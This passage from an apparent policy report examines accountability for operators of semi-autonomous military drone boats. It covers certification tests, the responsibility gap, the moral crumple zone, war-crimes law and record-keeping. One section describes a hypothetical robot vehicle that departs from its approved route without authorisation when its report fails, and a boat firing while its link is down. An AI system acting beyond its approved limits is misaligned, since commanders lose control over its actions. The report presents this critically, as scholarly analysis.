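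Services could set a measurable standard for operators too. Suppose the Navy wants sailors who catch more than 90% of their software's errors. It could plant 29 errors in a simulator session and pass only those who catch every one. A sailor who catches 90% on average would have this chance of passing:

0.9²⁹ = 0.047, or about 5%

If one recommendation in 20 were wrong, each sailor would have to judge 580 of them, which would take just under five hours at 30 seconds each. The test would also be harsh, because even a sailor who catches 98% of errors would fail it about 44% of the time. A longer test that allowed a few misses would be fairer. Passing any such test in a simulator, where nobody is in danger, would not guarantee the same performance in combat, but it would still be much more informative than a certificate of attendance.

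The Navy could set the number of boats per sailor in a similar way, by adding boats in the simulator until sailors start to miss errors. It could then set a limit for live patrols based on those tests, and lower it when it expects jamming or fatigue. Commanders would lose some flexibility, but giving a sailor more boats than the tests support would require a deliberate exception.

Even a precise rule depends on somebody enforcing it. Under the American directive, the service that needs the operators also certifies them, and a service short of trained people has an incentive to be lenient. The directive does not require anyone to publish how many trainees fail or how often operators refuse a target. A government can also withdraw protections, as the Trump administration did when it ended the Pentagon's programme to reduce civilian harm.

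A binding treaty would face the same difficulty. An inspector can count missiles in a depot, but could not tell by looking at a drone boat how long its operator had to decide or how many other boats were on the operator's screen. That evidence would be in training records and mission logs, which armed forces guard because an enemy could use them to find weaknesses. States could agree to keep such logs and show them to an investigator after a suspected unlawful attack. The Senate committee's proposal for records of targeting data and logic would create some of that evidence in the United States, but the public would benefit only if Congress or the Pentagon released the findings.

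## Legal and moral argument: who answers when a supervised system does wrong

Investigators can use a mission log to establish which button a sailor pressed, but not whether the sailor deserves blame. Governments that rely on trained operators assume someone will be answerable if a supervised weapon kills the wrong people, but philosophers have doubted this for more than 20 years.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "responsible", which can mean that a person deserves blame, owes an explanation, must pay compensation or had a duty to prevent the harm. A sailor can owe an explanation for an attack without deserving blame for it.

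### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine does harm and nobody meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, whose argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
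2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict its future behaviour.
3. We therefore cannot fairly hold either of them responsible for it.

Operating manuals helped to settle who was responsible for what older machines did. A crane operator answered for what the crane did if it worked as its manual described, but not if the brakes failed, because the operator then no longer had enough control to be blamed. A learning machine, however, can do something that no manual describes even though nothing has broken.

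The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the idea that the less people can control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. On that reading, the responsibility gap widens gradually as the operator's influence shrinks.

The best reply is that people can know the risk of a mistake without being able to predict a particular one. If tests show that a boat's software mislabels one fishing vessel in 20, a commander who sends it among 100 fishing vessels should expect about five false labels. A commander who deploys the boat accepts responsibility for that risk, and an operator who activates it knowing the error rate accepts a share. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap.

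This reply is persuasive when the tests resembled the real patrol and the commander saw the results. It is also stronger when the developer freezes the software before launch. The German research institute GIGA warns that machine-learning systems change unpredictably during use, which would make a legal review before deployment meaningless. A navy can avoid that problem by not fielding weapons that keep learning at sea, but even weapons with frozen software can encounter weather or vessels that the tests didn't include.

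Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He argued that a war can be just only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. In his view, programmers are not to blame if they warned users that the weapon might choose the wrong target. Blaming the commander is unfair if the weapon really chooses for itself, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

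The step about the commander is the easiest to dispute. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells will miss, and answers for taking that risk. Sparrow thought the comparison broke down as weapons became more autonomous, because their errors would come from their own choices. But the software on the six boats only sorts images by patterns it has learned, so a false label is more like a stray shell than a soldier's disobedience. Sparrow's argument would be stronger against a weapon that could choose how to carry out a broad order.

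The concern has also entered the diplomatic debate. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for a group of scholars who want limits on military robots, list a likely lack of accountability as one of the three main arguments for human control.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a standard for meaningful human control that does not require anyone to watch every shot. It has two conditions:

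- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If people want to spare fishermen, the boat should behave differently when the vessel in front of it is a trawler.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count people as part of the system, so training operators can improve tracking even though it cannot make a boat's camera better at telling a trawler from a warship. If a sailor learns that a fishing fleet has left port and moves the patrol, the whole system has responded to a reason the boat could not detect. Once the link drops, the sailor can no longer contribute in this way, and the boat responds only to the reasons that the developer and commander built into its software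 and limits.

Training does much more to satisfy the tracing condition. A good course teaches a sailor what the software gets wrong and what the sailor will answer for. The Navy's job standards for Robotics Warfare Specialists include no task for checking the software's classifications, so a sailor could meet those standards without the understanding that tracing requires. Another person, such as the commander, could satisfy the condition instead. But if only an engineer knows about a fault and only the sailor expects to answer for the boat, neither meets both parts of the condition.

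One objection is that the conditions set no minimum. A navy could claim to satisfy tracking with a boat that recognises fishing vessels four times out of five. This does not defeat the theory, because it specifies what to measure and policymakers can set the minimum, but the theory alone is not enough to certify a boat or a crew.

A system can also meet one condition without the other. Suppose a well-trained sailor has signed for the boat and knows that its software confuses trawlers with warships, but a jammer then cuts the link. The sailor satisfies tracing, but the boat still cannot respond to the presence of a trawler, so the navy would have someone to blame even though nobody controlled the weapon.

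### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in Elish's comparison the operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, applies the term to people in the loop of military systems, who may appear to be the main decision makers even though they have little influence over the result.

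The argument is that operators of highly automated systems will tend to take the blame for faults that others built in. It depends on two claims: that people look for the human closest to the harm after an accident, and that this human may have had little power to prevent it.

Talking about "the loop" may make this worse. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the phrase reassures us about accountability without setting a standard for what the human contributes. DiNapoli also points out that people can draw the loop wherever they like. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. Similarly, an investigator who draws the loop around the final approval of a target will find only the sailor, while one who draws it around the whole patrol will also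 find the commander who chose the area.

Operators do not always take the blame, however. The US military ultimately punished nobody over the Vincennes shootdown. An operator can also deserve blame, for example for ignoring a five-second check. Elish's idea is most useful as a warning to compare the blame an operator receives with the power they had.

A specialist rating could increase the blame placed on operators. The Navy's order creating the RW rating described RW sailors as the service's experts in computer vision and autonomy, so a court or a newspaper might blame them for missing errors that it would forgive an ordinary sailor for missing. If the rating gives them no additional time, information or authority, they could be held to a higher standard without having any more control over the system.

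The reply is that expertise gives operators standing to refuse or abort. A commander can easily overrule a junior sailor who says only that a contact "looks wrong", but has a reason to wait if the sailor can explain that the software often mistakes a net winch for a missile launcher. The rating also has its own chiefs, who can support a sailor's objection and may have seen the same fault on an earlier tour.

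But standing is weaker than authority, and the Navy has not published a rule on whether a sailor may stop a boat without asking. If the Navy punishes honest mistakes in both directions, including a wrong abort that lets a real attacker through, a sailor with a doubtful contact has no safe choice, and the charge against the rating is fair. A protected right to abort would answer much of that charge.

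A human operator may also hold back for reasons other than doubt about the target. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) stresses that the law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets without requiring them, which leaves room for mercy. A machine that fires at every lawful target would never show mercy, even if it followed the rules better than people do. The argument applies more to commanders than to sailors, though, because a sailor usually has to obey a lawful order to attack.

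### How the law divides responsibility

The law of war does not specify how far a person must be able to intervene in an attack. McFarland identifies one limit in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, which is that personnel must be able to intervene enough to meet their existing legal duties. For example, forces must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. If a boat's operator cannot cancel an attack, the mission's planners must meet that duty another way, such as by keeping the boat away from civilian traffic.

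Some lawyers would accept a smaller role for operators. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) cites Shin-Shin Hua of the University of Cambridge, who considers autonomous weapons strong candidates to replace human operators because the weapons can use so much data. Even if these weapons made fewer mistakes, removing operators would leave fewer people whose knowledge and choices a court could examine after an attack.

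A court trying someone for a war crime has to consider what that person knew and intended. The International Criminal Court's statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, and its general rule requires both intent and knowledge. On the prevailing reading, recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) is not enough. But the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that a reckless attack on civilians could be a war crime. Neither approach covers an honest mistake or carelessness.

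Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires that someone else committed a crime, and a semi-autonomous boat cannot commit one. If the boat fires by itself, or its operator makes an honest mistake, command responsibility does not apply, and a prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision was criminal.

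A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even if no individual is guilty, and may have to pay compensation. A claimant must still show that the state broke a rule, and the state can answer that its forces took feasible precautions and made a reasonable mistake. Governments sometimes pay without admitting liability, as when the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655.

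Military discipline has the lowest threshold for holding someone responsible. Under American military law, a service member who neglects a duty they knew or should have known about can be guilty of dereliction, even if they were only careless. Commanders can also reprimand people or remove them from their posts without a trial. A mistaken attack is therefore much more likely to lead to discipline than to a war crimes trial.

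Civilian engineers who build a weapon generally aren't subject to military discipline. Victims might sue the supplier, but American suppliers can often avoid liability for a design that the government approved. A supplier can't use that defence if it knew of a danger and failed to warn the government.

### The six boats in court

Suppose the six-boat patrol takes place during an armed conflict, since the law on war crimes does not apply otherwise. The boats' software sometimes misidentifies a net winch as a missile launcher, a fault the developer found in testing. When the lost link returns, the screen shows the fishing vessel labeled hostile, with a request for approval. The sailor approves, and the boat kills the fishing crew.

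In the first case, the sailor is well trained. Instructors planted this fault in simulator sessions and taught the sailor to check the camera and the vessel's identification signal. They also explained that most alerts on a patrol like this are false, about five in six by the earlier figures.

If the sailor makes both checks and the vessel still looks like an attacker, the approval is probably a reasonable mistake. If the sailor skips the checks, dereliction would be fairly easy to prove, and a prosecutor could also argue recklessness because the sailor knew the label was more likely to be wrong than right. The sailor's best defence might be the workload. If tests had supported assigning no more than four boats to one sailor and the commander assigned six, the commander helped cause the skipped checks.

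Now consider a sailor with the same badge whose instructors never showed the fault. This sailor has seen hundreds of correct labels and honestly believes this one. There is no intent or recklessness, and probably no dereliction, unless standing orders required the checks anyway. The investigation should then turn to the people who knew about the winch problem:

- If the developer told the Navy and the training staff left the fault out of the course, the staff may have neglected their duty, and whoever certified the sailor's training has to explain why.
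- If the commander knew and sent the boats to a fishing ground anyway, the commander may have been reckless.
- If the developer told nobody, everyone in uniform may have acted reasonably, and the supplier has the most to answer for.

| Kind of responsibility | Sailor knew of the fault and skipped the checks | Sailor never learned of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| War crime by the sailor | Possible if recklessness is enough; unlikely under the International Criminal Court's statute | No |
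| Command responsibility | Possible if the sailor committed a crime that the commander should have prevented or punished | No, because the sailor committed no crime |
| State responsibility | Likely | Likely, especially if the Navy knew of the fault |
| Military discipline | Likely for the sailor; possible for a commander who assigned too many boats | More likely for those who knew of the fault and left it out of training |

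The result changes if the weapon is an operator-supervised autonomous one and fires while the link is down. Neither sailor approved the attack or could have stopped it. The trained sailor might be at fault for something earlier, such as failing to warn the commander that the boat could still fire without a link, a warning the untrained sailor would not have known to give. The commander who let the weapon stay active near a fishing ground and the developer who designed it to fire without a link have much more to explain than either sailor.

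Training gives operators the knowledge that makes a careless approval blameworthy. A service could therefore protect its sailors from prosecution by teaching them less, though this would make mistakes more likely. Lawyers are still working on how far ignorance should excuse people. International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026) includes an article by Jonathan Kwik on criminal liability for "Not Knowing the Knowable". One practical answer would be a list of known faults that the developer must update, the commander must read and the sailor must practise handling before a patrol. Anyone who skipped their part would be neglecting their own duty.

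### Judgement over the whole life cycle

The legal scholar Lena Trabucco proposes that people exercise judgement throughout a weapon's life. She developed the idea in three articles for International Law Studies and summarised it in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*. Developers exercise judgement when they choose training data and design the screen. Commanders exercise it when they set the area, the permitted targets and the rules for using force. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and end an attack that goes wrong. Trabucco argues that operators may have the least control of the three groups, so policy should not treat them as the main safeguard.

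This fits the six-boat case well, because the most useful decisions came before the watch. However, GIGA argues that spreading responsibility among commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers creates an "accountability void", since none of them understands or controls enough to be guilty. Trabucco answers that states must specify who exercises judgement, when and where. That would help, provided states name the person responsible for each decision.

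The Navy would need records of the boat's training data, known faults and legal review, and of the commander's reasons for choosing the limits. Commanders would need authority to refuse a boat whose test results they had not seen, and operators would need authority to end an attack. Getting the developer's records may be the hardest part, because a developer has little reason to hand over evidence of its own mistakes.

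### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing control with command. Many Western armies practise mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose and limits of a mission and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this to machines. They reject the idea of an accountability gap because a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment.

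Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander approves a route and orders the vehicle to report any detour that would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails and the vehicle goes ahead. The commander approves the detour while it is under way, and the soldier reaches the hospital. Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, because the vehicle served the commander's purpose.

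The example works because the unapproved decision was a change of route. If one of the six boats went beyond its orders and attacked a vessel while its link was down, later approval could not undo any deaths. For armed boats, the scheme would have to bar the machine from making certain decisions itself. Hepworth and colleagues mention a possible basis for this in the work of S. Kate Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023. Devitt proposed advance control directives, modelled on the instructions patients leave about future medical care. A commander could sign one requiring the weapon to lock whenever the link fails.

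The claim about the chain of decisions is true, but it proves less than Hepworth and colleagues suggest. Tracing the chain identifies the people who took part, but some or all of them may have acted reasonably. Hepworth and colleagues also place accountability partly with the military unit, which may suit an inquiry or a compensation claim but is less useful to a criminal court that has to judge individuals.

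Under this model, the records must include the exact order, the machine's confirmation of its interpretation of that order, every report it sent or failed to send, and each departure from its limits. The commander needs authority to deny the machine the use of force. An operator who is not the commander needs to know whether they can change the order during the mission or only pass on reports.

### Operators as animal handlers

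Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares the operator of an AI weapon to the handler of a military dog. A dog can disobey, and its handler cannot see why it acts as it does, but the handler knows from experience when it is likely to make a mistake. The handler answers for the decision to let it off the leash. Wood argues that the operators of AI weapons should accept responsibility in the same way.

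In return, handlers would know more and have more power than most operators do now. They would help train the AI, try to trick or break it, help investigate failures and have a say in its retraining. They would also have to halt any strike they judged too dangerous to civilians, even if an officer had ordered the mission. Of the four proposals, this one gives the operator the clearest authority to refuse, and so the most direct protection against becoming a crumple zone.

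The comparison is weaker on knowledge. A handler works with one dog for a long time, while the sailor has six boats, and a software update could change how all of them behave overnight. Wood accepts that an error can spread across a network of machines, unlike a dog's mistake. Wood also relies on handlers' gut feelings, which need accurate feedback to become reliable. In the experiment with the random robot, people became more confident when it agreed with them, even though its agreement was random.

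Handlers might also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Wood suggests that handlers bond with the software and treat the vehicle carrying it as replaceable.

A navy that adopted this model would need a logbook for each operator, recording which software versions they had trained with, which failures they had seen and when they had refused to use the system. The navy should also retrain operators after major updates. Otherwise, operators would take on a handler's responsibility without the experience that handlers have.

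### Agency shared between people and machines

In a paper published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Bode doubts that we can separate the human's decision from the machine's so neatly. By the time a sailor considers a contact, the software has already determined what to display and how to label it. Bode describes agency, the capacity to make choices and act, as distributed between people and machines. An arrangement can give more agency to either, and armed forces should map how each of theirs divides it.

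This is a good description of the six-boat watch, but it does not establish who should answer for an attack. As Bode recognises, international law needs humans to hold accountable. A careless sailor could even use the description as an excuse, claiming that the decision was partly the machine's. It is more useful before an attack, for finding jobs in which the operator has too little influence to be fairly blamed.

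*Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the AutoPractices Project led by Bode, makes the idea easier to test. It defines human agency as three capacities: to understand a system and foresee its effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that can affect the system's use. The well-trained sailor understands the system but cannot act once the link is lost, and a working link lets the untrained sailor act without that understanding.

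The toolkit draws on the views of 49 participants from law, technology, politics and the military. They recommend documenting the limits of training data, keeping decisions traceable through tests and updates, recording malfunctions and incidents, and having operators keep practising how to check the machine's output. The toolkit does not report a trial showing that these measures reduce mistakes. Using them would require someone with the authority to change a job when the mapping shows that its operator has too little influence, for example by removing two boats from the sailor's screen.

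### What a fair log would contain

A log can create a moral crumple zone. The operator's clicks are the easiest thing for a control station to record. If an investigator has only those clicks, the sailor will look responsible for the attack, because nothing shows that the commander ignored a warning about fishing boats or that the developer knew about the winch.

| Person | What the log should record |
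|---|---|
| Developer | Software version, known faults, and when the Navy received each warning |
| Commander | Area, hours, permitted targets, number of boats per sailor, and any warning overruled |
| Trainer or certifying officer | Which faults the sailor practised, and the results |
| Operator | What the screen showed, which evidence the sailor opened, how long the sailor had, and any attempt to abort |

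The boat should also store its own copy of the sensor data, the label and the state of the link, because the control station receives nothing while the link is down. If the boat sinks, that copy may be lost, and the record of what people decided before launch may be the only evidence left.
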